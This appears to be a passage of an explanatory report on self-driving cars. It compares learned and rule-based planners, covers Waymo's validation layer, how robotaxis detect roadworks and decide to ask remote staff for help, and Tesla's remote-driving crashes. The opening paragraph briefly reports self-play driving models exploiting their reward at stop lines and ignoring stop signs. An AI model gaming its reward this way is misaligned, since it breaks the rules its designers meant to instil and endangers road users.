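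*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only against copies of themselves can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a smaller project that trained models on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of driving there. The models exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The stop-sign failure counts against learning everything, because stopping at a stop sign is one of the easiest rules to write down.

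### How learned planners caught up with written ones

A simple rule-based planner clearly outscored learned ones in a 2023 study. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner scores between 0 and 100 in each 15-second scenario for progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger, and usually gets zero if it causes a crash.

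Their planner, PDM-Closed, follows the centre of the lane. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five speeds with three sideways positions. It then simulates each one, assuming everyone else keeps a constant speed and direction, and picks the best. If the best one would still lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. In traffic that reacts to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92, while the best learned planner scored 72. Even the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car in front, scored 77.

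The learned planners had looked better in open-loop tests, which compare a planner's predicted path with what the human driver did but never let the planner drive. One very simple learned model scored 86 in open-loop tests but 54 in closed-loop tests, where the planner controls the car. In one scenario, it was extrapolating its own errors within half a second and eventually left the road, another example of compounding errors.

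The comparison favored PDM-Closed in some ways. The planner cannot change lanes, and the scoring function it uses to pick a path closely resembles nuPlan's own. The surrounding cars also ran on the Intelligent Driver Model, which Dauner and colleagues admit makes them unrealistically passive. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those cars with more realistic learned traffic, rule-based planners scored lower and learned ones scored higher.

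Learned planners have since closed most of the gap even on the original test, mainly through reinforcement learning. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) got the highest score by combining PDM-Closed with a learned planner called FlowDrive. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) showed that a textbook method still does well. All scores below are for the same 1,118 scenarios with reactive traffic.

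| Planner | How it chooses a path | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | learned by imitation | 72 | Dauner and colleagues |
| Intelligent Driver Model | written formula | 77 | Dauner and colleagues |
| FlowDrive | learned from recordings | 85.4 | Le Large and colleagues |
| Textbook lattice planner | written | 90.4 | Look |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 90.6 | Jaeger and colleagues |
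| PDM-Closed | written | 92 | Dauner and colleagues |
| Gigaflow | reinforcement learning, self-play | 93.8 | Le Large and colleagues |
| Mosaic | written and learned, with a shared check | 94.2 | Le Large and colleagues |

*RAD-LAD* (2026) still finds that planners trained purely by imitation often follow safety constraints poorly when they control the car. Differences of a point or two between the best planners mean little, though. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 of Gigaflow's collisions on nuPlan and attributed nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians walking into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. They also note that nuPlan does not penalise running a red light, so a high score is weak evidence that a planner obeys traffic law. On CARLA, PDM-Lite, which gets advance notice of hazards, still beat CaRL by 73 to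 64.

These tests also give the planner the true position of every object. To remove that advantage, Look took UniAD, a 2023 model that learns every step from camera images to the planned path. He kept its perception and replaced only its planner, trying sixteen textbook planners in turn. He ran them through 436 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator.

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat UniAD's planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. The best one hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit one in 31. But it did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD didn't predict the turn. A newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, and the simulator doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. Look's experiment is therefore better evidence about one older model's planner than about learned planning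 in general.

### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve say they run

UniAD is an example of end-to-end driving, in which developers train one model to do the whole job, from sensor data to a path or steering command. Training can then use errors in the final path to adjust every part of the model, including the parts that interpret images. In a traditional system, engineers decide what the perception software passes to the planner. If they provided for "pedestrian" but not for "officer about to lower his arm", the planner never gets the information about the officer's arm. A drawback of end-to-end models is that people may be unable to interpret the numbers passing through them.

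Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, for example, this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A third uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. Waymo trains the parts together but also makes them produce readable outputs, such as objects and road layout. Because the full model is too big for a car, Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour. A separate validation layer on the vehicle then checks the smaller model's paths.

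Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for letting data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what matters. The company still rejects pure end-to-end driving because both outsiders and engineers would struggle to see how the system reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made the same case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), warning that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't retry when they do.

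Tesla and the British company Wayve both promote end-to-end driving. The term refers to how a company trains its model, so a car could still have hand-written limits between the model and the brakes. Thirumalai's warning is a competitor's opinion, not evidence of what software either company runs.

Waymo has documented the outline of its design, but its claims about how well the design works are harder to check. It calls the validation layer independent and a "hard backstop", but does not say in either post which rules the layer enforces, how often it rejects a path, or how many dangerous paths it has missed. Waymo also had reason to want good publicity, since the 2025 post came after several pets had died in incidents with its cars. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, described the post as an attempt to build trust.

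### From one incident to a retrained model

A developer might use training to fix the fault in which a Waymo car lost sight of the officer directing traffic. Waymo has published the general steps of its training loop, but not how it applied them to this case.

Engineers would first look for more examples, because a driving model trained on the single incident might learn only about that junction. They would want every recorded case of a passing lorry hiding an officer at a junction, including those where the car behaved well. At Waymo, a model called the Critic reviews driving logs and flags poor driving, and riders and local residents also report problems.

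Software then labels the recording. It can use footage of the officer reappearing, which the car did not yet have, to mark where the officer probably stood throughout. The developer also needs a better action to train on, such as waiting until the officer comes back into view. Waymo says it generates improved alternative behaviours from flagged events.

Engineers can then use the simulator to create more examples by varying the lorry, the weather and how long the lorry hides the officer. Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that starts with a real event and continues it with generated camera and lidar data, so the scene can develop differently from the recording. The examples should also include officers who actually leave, or the car may learn to keep waiting for an officer who has gone.

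The developer retrains the model on the new examples mixed with ordinary driving, then tests it on versions of the scene held out of training. It must also rerun a large library of older situations, because retraining adjusts numbers that the model uses everywhere. Training on scenes with officers could in principle make the car hesitate near roadworkers in similar jackets. Waymo says that the Critic verifies fixes in simulation and that it releases a new version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. It gives no figures in these posts for how often retraining makes an older skill worse.

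Academic tests suggest that the basic loop can work, at least in simulation. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that a middling planner rose to first or second place on every nuPlan test among the learned planners compared. The comparison excluded planners that rely heavily on rule-based corrections.

Requests to remote staff can supply training examples too. Motional, a robotaxi company that grew out of nuTonomy, told Markey that path plans reviewed by its remote agents can become training data, to reduce the need for help and share lessons across the fleet. It reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in March 2026. Motional credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance for the drop, but doesn't say how much the reviewed plans contributed. The percentages are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show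 how many requests there were.

### Checking a path without understanding the model

A regulator cannot find the new rule about officers by inspecting the retrained model. The usual reply is that the regulator does not need to if a simpler system can check every path before the car follows it.

Mosaic shows how such a check works. At each step, two planners, PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive, each propose a path. The checker assumes that other road users keep a constant speed and direction, and rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds. The car follows the remaining path with the best score. If the checker rejects both paths, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², which happened in 197 of 166,806 steps. Engineers can trace each rejection to a particular planner and a predicted collision.

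The check cut the number of collisions Mosaic caused in the 1,118 scenarios from 40 to 16. Using two planners instead of one did not reduce collisions further, since the planners caused 15 and 17 when each ran alone with the same checker. Having two did improve the overall score, because one planner often had a usable path when the other did not.

Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions. They attributed ten to benchmark faults that no planner could have avoided and two to the scoring system assigning blame to the wrong vehicle. The other four came from perception noise and the assumption of constant speed and direction. A car that suddenly turns across the robotaxi's path breaks that assumption, just as UniAD's forecasts failed when cars steered at Look's planners. Two seconds is also short notice at high speed, because above about 72 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs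 more distance to stop for a stationary obstacle than it covers in two seconds at its initial speed.

A checker that relies on the same perception as the planner can miss the same person. The Cruise car had lost track of the woman beneath it, so a collision check using that car's list of objects would have missed her too. Shared errors could also be a concern for Waymo, because its 2025 description says the part of its model that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. Waymo may have other safeguards against such errors, but it has not described them in enough detail for outsiders to judge. It also calls the validation layer "AI-based", so a regulator may have to work out how to inspect the checker as well.

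Some developers reverse the arrangement and let written rules handle routine driving. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the rule-based planner PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its candidate paths score zero, and then a learned policy takes over. This gets the car past situations where the rules produce no usable path. But the policy handling those situations was trained with a reward that covered only avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal.

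Checkers also have difficulty with rules unrelated to collisions. In a harder set of tests, Mosaic scored only about 18 out of 100 in construction zones, no better than either of its two planners alone, though there were only ten such scenarios. A checker can reject a path into a closed, empty lane only if the car has detected the closure.

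## Recognising an unfamiliar road layout and deciding to ask

Roadworks are a hard test of whether a car can detect that it has misread the road. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorkIng* that developers usually assume stable lane markings, predictable signs and uniform traffic flow when they define an operational design domain, and that highway roadworks break all three assumptions. They recorded the same motorway site twice, about a week apart, and found that its layout had changed slightly. They also compare six sets of national and regional standards, which differ in their signs and in the colours of temporary lane markings.

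At roadworks, the old lane lines are often still visible, with cones running diagonally across them. *WZPlanner* (2026) therefore trains a model to predict the boundaries of the roadworks separately from those of the lanes. Software that represents only lanes and obstacles might treat each cone as a separate obstacle to steer round, and drive between two of them into the closed lane.

No sensor measures misunderstanding directly, so developers have to rely on indirect signs of it.

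### A street that no longer matches the map

One sign of an unfamiliar layout is a difference between the street and the stored map. *LT-Gaussian* (2025) describes a way to find changes in shape. The software first lines up live lidar data with the old map, then searches the map for a match to each lidar point. A missing match means something new has appeared, such as a barrier. The software also searches the live data for a match to each map point, and a missing match there suggests that something has gone, such as a kerb.

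Lane paint is flat, so comparing shapes can miss it. *Diff-Net* (2021) projects the mapped features onto a camera image from the camera's viewpoint and uses a trained network to identify differences between the two. The older approach detected objects in the image first and then compared them with the map, so a detection error could cause a false report of a change.

Engineers have few examples of real road changes to train and test these detectors on, so they often make artificial edits to maps. *M3TR* (2024) argues that most artificial edits don't match what the sensors recorded, whereas real changes follow a local pattern and leave most of the map unchanged. *Trust, but Verify* (2022), which uses real changes, notes that a change in lane layout stays in view for far more video frames than a change to a pedestrian crossing. A car therefore gets more chances to notice a change in lane layout.

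False alarms are a bigger problem than one might expect from the published accuracies. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) cites a system that detected changes to traffic signs in dashcam video with 85% accuracy. Suppose a car passes 1,000 mapped signs, five of which have changed, and its detector is right 85% of the time for both changed and unchanged signs. It will catch about four of the five changes and raise about 149 false alarms. The developer can reduce false alarms by requiring the same result from several frames or several cars, but the first car to reach a new closure has no other car's results to check against.

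A mismatch also shows only that the map is out of date, not which lane is now open. It doesn't help the car respond to a police officer, because maps don't include police officers.

### No acceptable path, or no movement

A second sign is that every path the planner can generate breaks a firm rule. This was rare in the Mosaic tests. The cause may simply be a pedestrian standing close to the car, so a developer would probably want the car to ask for help only if the problem lasts a few seconds.

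A car may understand a scene but still ask for help because it isn't allowed to take the available path. Waymo's cars, for example, don't normally drive across private driveways. Waymo describes a case on a blocked, narrow street in which remote staff guided a car to make more room for a truck. May Mobility, which also runs driverless vehicles, builds its service around this kind of permission. According to its letter to Markey, remote staff suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

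The crudest way for a robotaxi to decide when to call for help is with a timer. Stanford's Junior used timeouts in 2007 to decide when it was stuck. A timer works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the delay, but it applies the same limit whatever the cause. With a short limit, the car will ask for help at long red lights, but it may hold up a bus if the limit is long and it is waiting behind a lorry that isn't going to move. Motional gives the example of a congested pick-up area, where a remote agent might suggest two lane changes to get round a blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

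A timer only catches errors of caution. It does nothing about a car that has misread the road and is still moving.

### Several readings that score alike

At the odd row of cones, the software might give a probability of 0.52 to "the right lane is closed" and 0.48 to "the left lane is closed". Engineers can express how undecided it is as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

- $p_i$ is the probability the software gives to reading $i$.
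- $H$ is zero when one reading has all the probability, and 1 when two readings are exactly equal.

Here $H$ is 0.999. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.02, it would be 0.14. The developer could have the car ask whenever $H$ exceeds a set value.

A Waymo patent application describes a similar threshold. Prosecution Insights' *Remote Assistance for an Autonomous Vehicle in Low Confidence Situations*, a page on a patent-tracking website, reproduces its claims. When something partly blocks the car's view, the car works out two options, such as staying where it is or passing the obstruction. If its confidence in them falls below a set threshold, it sends the options and its sensor data to a remote computer, where a person can choose one or propose another. In February 2026 the patent examiner rejected all 20 claims, partly because an application published in 2009 had already disclosed the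 idea, and Waymo has since responded. The application shows that Waymo has considered this design, but it is weak evidence that Waymo's cars use it.

Any such threshold depends on calibration, meaning that readings with a score of 0.98 are right about 98% of the time. If they are right only 80% of the time, the car is wrong ten times as often as it estimates, and it won't ask for help in many cases where it should. The right answer also has to be among the readings the software considers. If a crew has closed both lanes, the probabilities for "left" and "right" can still add up to one, even though neither is right.

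### Scenes unlike the training data

A learned model will usually produce an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Engineers call such an input out of distribution and commonly look for one in two ways. The first is to compare the model's internal representation of the scene with those of its training scenes, and flag the scene if the nearest ones are far away. The second is to train several models separately and check whether their outputs differ, since the outputs are less likely to match where the models had no training data.

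Neither method directly detects whether the car has misunderstood the scene. A bus with a strange advertisement on its side can look very unusual and still be an ordinary bus. The cones in the example, by contrast, are familiar objects on a familiar road, and only their arrangement is odd.

The car also has to detect the cones before it can recognise that their layout is unusual. Xie and colleagues found that object detectors using both cameras and lidar did substantially better than camera-only ones at their motorway site, by day and by night. Among detectors trained only on real recordings, those using lidar alone did best at night. These results come from a single site and may not hold elsewhere.

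Officers directing traffic are harder still, and there is little public data to train on. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, identifies only one public dataset of police gestures. It has 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese police signals. By design, its labels begin after each gesture has started, which may teach a model to respond late.

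Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested how well general models that take in both images and text could describe and classify traffic gestures, including those of authority figures, without training for the task. Some could interpret the gestures, but the researchers judged none accurate and robust enough to trust. Robotaxi companies have far more recordings of their own, so their systems may do better. Still, one of Waymo's November recalls shows that an officer can cause trouble even for a car that has read the gestures correctly.

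### Confident mistakes

These signs don't help if the car misreads the road without showing any of them. Most public tests measure whether a model gets the path right but don't measure whether it can detect its own errors.

*Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six vision-language models could plan a path through American roadworks from images. A path failed if it was more than 50 pixels from the human driver's path on average and more than 100 pixels from it at the end. Overall, the models failed in 68% of cases. When a scene was counted as failed if more than half of its cases failed, the failure rate ranged from 70% of scenes for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 82% for SimLingo, a model built for driving. As a group, the three driving models did no better than the three general ones.

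A path can differ from the human's and still be safe, so the 68% is not a crash rate. An error in pixels also doesn't convert directly into metres. The general models are old, and none of the six is a complete robotaxi system. The scenes where every model failed matter more for help requests. Liao and colleagues found eight recurring patterns among these failures. If separately trained models share a weakness, they may agree with each other and still be wrong, and a detector that relies on disagreement would miss the error.

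Liao and colleagues describe a system that stores past failures together with code that corrects them, looks up cases that resemble the current scene, and runs the matching code. With one model, this cut the average error by about two thirds. A developer could also have the car ask for help when the current scene resembles a past failure, since the model may be wrong there even if its confidence is high.

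The best-documented mistakes by real robotaxis led to a Waymo recall before the November recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway roadworks. In six cases, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. In the other seven, all on one day in May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. In a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple said that a Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police following.

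Waymo attributed the fault to the software failing to recognise the roadworks, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is the kind of mistake about priorities that worries advocates of written rules. It can also make a "no acceptable path" trigger fail, because software that gives the closure too little weight can treat a path into the closed lane as acceptable.

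Waymo's report does not say whether any of the 13 cars asked for help. Any request that was made did not keep the car out, and a remote agent who only responds to requests would have had no reason to look at a car that did not ask.

Detecting a hazard is also not enough if the car responds too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall of cars that might slow down but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

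### When asking is worth the wait

A simple model illustrates how sure a car should be before it stops asking remote humans for help. It does not describe any company's software.

- $p$ is the chance that the car's own reading is wrong.
- $q$ is the chance that the car acts on a wrong human answer.
- $w$ is the cost of waiting.
- $L$ is the cost of an error.

If the car acts on its own reading, its expected cost is $pL$. If it asks, it always pays $w$ and still has a chance $q$ of making the error, so its expected cost is $w + qL$. Asking is cheaper when $pL$ is greater than $w + qL$. Dividing both sides by $L$ gives:

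$$p > q + \frac{w}{L}$$

Suppose the car acts on a wrong answer once in 100 requests, so $q$ is 0.01. Suppose too that one error is as bad as a thousand waits, so $w/L$ is 0.001. The threshold is then 0.011, and the car should ask if it is less than 98.9% sure.

| Chance the car is wrong | Expected cost of acting alone | Expected cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (the odd cones) | 0.48 L | 0.011 L | ask |
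| 0.05 | 0.05 L | 0.011 L | ask |
| 0.011 | 0.011 L | 0.011 L | equal |
| 0.005 | 0.005 L | 0.011 L | act alone |

In the last row, the car's confidence is 99.5%, and asking more than doubles the expected cost. Nearly all of the expected cost of asking comes from the risk of a wrong answer, so more accurate answers would reduce it, but hiring more agents to answer faster would hardly help.

The threshold should also change with the situation. If the worst outcome is ending up in the slower of two open lanes, an error might be only as bad as 20 waits. The threshold then rises to 0.06, and a car that is 95% sure should carry on without asking. If an error could kill a road worker, the threshold falls, but it can never fall below $q$, because a car that is more reliable than the human answers it acts on gains nothing by asking, however serious the error.

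That conclusion holds only if the human's answer replaces the car's reading. Suppose instead that the car in the last row goes ahead only when the agent agrees with it. If the two make mistakes independently, they will both be wrong 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 of the time. They will disagree about 1.5% of the time, and each disagreement might add ten more waits. The expected loss from asking is now about 0.0012 L, well below the 0.005 L from acting alone. So it can be worth asking a remote human for a second opinion even when the car is very sure. But the agent sees the road through the car's cameras, so the two may well make the same mistakes, and a car can still act on a wrong answer, as one did in Austin.

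The model treats $p$ as known, but the car has only an estimate. If a car is about to enter a closed lane and estimates that its chance of error is near zero, it will not ask for help at any sensible threshold.

It also assumes that the car can stop safely while it waits. Suppose stopping in a fast lane carries a 2% chance of a collision as harmful as the error. Then $w/L$ rises from 0.001 to 0.021, and the threshold from 0.011 to 0.031. A car with a 2% chance of being wrong should ask under the first threshold, but does better to keep going under the second. In practice it has other options, such as slowing down while it asks or getting onto the shoulder first.

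### What a help request indicates

Waymo's cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed without it. In its letter to Markey, the company called this a safety redundancy. This makes sense if the answer serves as a second opinion and the car loses little time by asking.

A request for help therefore doesn't always mean the car has failed. Some requests come from cars that would have driven correctly anyway. The cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers, for example when a van blocking the lane drives off. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as when Waymo's remote agents check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning. Requests for permission, like those at May Mobility, would also add to the total.

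The number of requests also leaves out the most dangerous cases, in which a car needs help but doesn't ask. A fleet that asks 100 times and needs the answer five times would have a better record than one that asks twice and once drives into a closed lane without asking. A company could also change its number of requests by raising or lowering the threshold at which its cars ask for help, with no change in how well they understand the road.

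Waymo is therefore right to say that the raw number is not "material" to judging its ADS. But the senator had also asked what proportion of remote sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would be more informative, but Waymo withheld it as confidential. May Mobility objected that companies' figures are impossible to compare without standard definitions. Companies should agree on definitions, but the lack of them is a poor reason to publish nothing. The most useful figure would be how often a car should have asked for help and didn't. To estimate it, a company would have to search its driving logs for mistakes the car made without requesting help.

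### Waiting for an answer

While a Waymo car waits for an answer from a remote human, it keeps using new information, so it may be able to proceed without the answer if an officer waves it through.

Some requests do keep the car waiting, however. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo told California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, that the cars then wait until an agent has dealt with the request. Agents usually respond promptly, but they did not when a blackout in San Francisco led many cars to send requests at once. The ADS is still driving while the car waits for an agent.

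Motional's cars generally stop before asking for help. In its letter to Markey, Motional says that when a vehicle meets atypical traffic controls in a pick-up area, it stops safely and then sends its request along with a proposed plan. Most of the company's remote interactions happen when the car is stationary or moving very slowly.

A car on a freeway has much less room to wait for an answer. If an answer takes five seconds, a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres before it arrives, so the car would have to recognise a closure from at least that far away. A lorry in front may hide the signs. In half of Xie and colleagues' simulated roadworks scenarios, a vehicle ahead blocks the view. A car in doubt should probably slow down early, before it knows whether it needs help. Waymo's June software update made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Waymo also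 changed its operations to allow more remote assistance for cars that had already entered one.

A car that slows to well below the speed of surrounding traffic becomes a hazard too. If it stops in a live lane, a driver behind may not notice in time or may swerve into the next lane. A stopped car can also block the exit that other stranded cars need. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free certain cars before others.

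If a Waymo car stops partly in a fast lane, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. In February 2026 the company said nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control at low speed as a last resort, partly to move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo, Zoox and Motional all say that their cars can pull over or come to a controlled stop without help if the connection fails. In roadworks, though, barriers often take up the shoulder, so the car may have to stop in the lane and wait for a field crew to get through the queued traffic.

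## Remote advice or remote driving

When a robotaxi stops where it shouldn't, a remote operator can get it moving either by advising the ADS or by taking over the steering and speed. Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla said it lets staff drive its cars remotely, though Waymo has built a tool that comes close to remote driving.

The difference matters most when the car's software and the remote human interpret a scene differently. If the software mistakes a cloud of steam for a solid object, it will reject every path through the steam that an assistant proposes, and someone may have to fetch the car. A remote driver could drive straight through. But if the object is real and the human has missed it, a car that can reject advice should stay put, while one under a remote driver's control may hit the object. A company that allows only advice accepts more stranded cars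 in return for some protection against its staff's mistakes.

### What the remote assistant sees

According to Waymo, the three-dimensional picture that its agents see beside the live video represents what the car perceives. The picture therefore contains the car's mistakes. If the software has missed a cone, the cone will appear in the video but not in the picture. An agent who compares the two may notice a misunderstanding that the car's question did not reveal. Rewinding the video helps when something important has gone out of sight, such as a police officer who has stepped behind a lorry.

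Zoox, which calls its remote staff tacticians, wrote to Markey that their tool also shows the sounds the ADS detects and its planned next action. A tactician could learn of a siren before the ambulance comes into view. Seeing the planned action lets a tactician notice that the car is about to make a mistake, even if the request for help was about something else. Motional gives its agents only the feeds from the outside cameras and sensors, with no view or sound from the cabin. Tesla's staff can talk to passengers who ask for help.

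The assistant sees all of this on a screen, where gaps and slopes are hard to judge. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. These limits matter less to someone answering "which lane is closed?" than to someone steering a car past a skip with a few centimetres to spare.

### Five kinds of answer

The companies' letters and Waymo's description of its fleet response mention several kinds of answer, from a fact about the scene to a complete path. No company explains separately how its software checks each kind, so the last two columns below are inferences from what each answer contains.

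| Answer | Example | What the ADS can check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | "That object is an empty bag." | Whether the way is otherwise clear | The bag is full of rubble |
| A closed lane | "The cones close the right lane." | Whether the left lane is free | The cones really close the left lane |
| A lane to use | "Take the outer lane." | Whether the car can merge safely | A sign reserves that lane for buses |
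| Approval of the car's plan | "Yes, cross the line and pass the van." | Whether the plan is still free of collisions | The van is about to pull away |
| A drawn path | "Reverse, then go round this way." | Whether the car fits and nothing is in the way | Why the space is empty |

Answers lower in the table generally influence the car's movements more, but they are not necessarily more dangerous. For example, a drawn path is a set of positions that the planner can already test for collisions, as in Waymo's recorded case of the cyclist.

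A false answer from a remote agent can cause harm earlier, because the software may use it to interpret the scene. If the agent says the wrong lane is closed, the planner can find a smooth, collision-free path into the roadworks, and that path could pass every later check. To prevent this, the planner has to treat the answer as evidence and keep weighing it against the cones, signs and workers it detects. Waymo says in its letter that the ADS keeps validating suggestions while it drives, although a federal investigation of a car that passed a school bus has raised doubts about how well this works.

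With approval, the car makes a plan before it contacts the agent. Motional's cars send the plan with details of the situation, and the agent approves it or suggests another. This is quicker than drawing a path, and the software works out the geometry. The risk is that a busy agent won't look for problems in a plan that seems sensible, and will approve a bad one.

At May Mobility, an agent's approval can also suspend a limit by letting a vehicle go outside its pre-approved behaviour. In rulebook terms, the agent lowers the priority of one rule for one manoeuvre. Avoiding a collision can still rank first, and the company says in its letter that its ADS must validate every suggestion and may reject, adjust or delay it. But the software cannot enforce a rule that the agent has told it to set aside. If the agent has overlooked the reason for that rule, the agent's own judgement is the only remaining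 protection against the mistake.

### Six companies that rule out remote driving

Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, May Mobility and Aurora told Markey that their remote staff do not drive and that the ADS decides whether to follow advice. Their reasons overlap, but the companies distinguish advice from driving in slightly different ways.

Aurora and May Mobility design their vehicles so that remote staff cannot drive them. May Mobility says its agents have "zero direct access" to the systems that govern speed, braking and steering. Aurora's trucks have no function for controlling those systems remotely, so, as Interiano points out, an outside attacker could not drive the trucks either. This is a good argument for remote advice over remote driving. An intruder who got into an advice tool could still send bad suggestions, but the truck could reject them.

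Interiano compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who support human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers but seems to describe similar work, since staff at both companies respond to requests from the vehicles.

Motional gives its remote agents a little more authority in unusual conditions. They can approve plans and suggest paths, and when a vehicle is at an emergency scene, they may also direct it to move somewhere or to stop safely while staff assess the situation. Motional says the ADS remains responsible for carrying out the movement safely and cannot hand its driving authority to a person. If remote staff can't resolve the problem, the car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it.

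Zoox's tacticians can assess a scene or suggest a path. Nuro says only that its assistants provide "limited, structured input", which its ADS, the Nuro Driver, can override. Structured input is easier to check than free-form instructions, because the developer can decide in advance what each permitted message means. But the assistant has nothing useful to send when the situation fits none of those messages.

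A car can depend heavily on remote humans even if they never drive it, for example if it needs advice at every second junction. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that people would see how far away true autonomy is if they knew how often remote assistants interacted with the cars. Her criticism applies to both remote advice and remote driving.

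Practice outside the United States is harder to establish. In its letter, Waymo contrasts itself with other American and Chinese firms, implying that they use remote driving. It links to a Business Insider guide to taking a robotaxi in China but names none of the Chinese firms. A competitor's passing remark is not enough to establish whether Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide use remote driving, or under what limits.

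### Tesla's rules for taking control

Tesla's remote staff can first advise the car, change its destination or a point on its route, lock or unlock its doors, and reboot its systems. They can also "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. As a last resort, according to Tesla's letter, they may take direct control for a limited time and purpose.

A remote operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access. The car then enforces a maximum of 10 mph. The letter also describes a stricter condition, that direct input can begin only from a standstill. Before accepting commands, the car checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems. It limits acceleration and may block some functions depending on its location.

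Tesla argues that this arrangement spares a stranded car from having to wait for someone to reach it. Remote driving can also help when advice fails because the ADS cannot find a path it accepts. In Austin in July 2025, for example, a car would not go forward.

Tesla described the arrangement more mildly in comments to California's utilities regulator. According to Thubron, in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, the company said that remote staff help only in unusual cases and that vehicles remain responsible for the driving task. Under SAE International's definitions, that can't be wholly true during direct control, because a person who steers a car remotely is performing part of the driving task, even at low speed.

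### Five collisions under remote control

In the Austin attempt, the remote operator turned the car left towards the opposite side of the street, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence. The report of this crash is one of 17 that Alvarez (2026) collected in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* after Tesla stopped redacting them. A remote operator was driving in two of the 17 crashes.

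A third collision happened in Houston in May 2026, when a car needed help leaving a dead-end road. According to Tesla's account, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car went onto a grassy slope and the operator then drove it into a hidden tree stump. Two more collisions in August brought the total to five, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

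Tesla has not published its latency. The table therefore includes how far each car would have travelled during an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Distance in 0.3 s | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph | 1.1 m | Alvarez |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m | Alvarez |
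| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | 0.3 m | Electrek |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV beside a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph | 5 cm | UA.News |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | 13 cm | UA.News |

Delay could have contributed to the two faster crashes, but it is a poor explanation for the Houston one, since the operator apparently did not know the stump was there. In Dallas and the Austin alley, the car may have needed only a few more centimetres to avoid contact. Somebody standing beside it could have seen the gap, so a limited view of the car's corners seems at least as likely a cause as a slow connection.

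The first two crashes happened even though each car carried a safety monitor, who had asked for the remote help.

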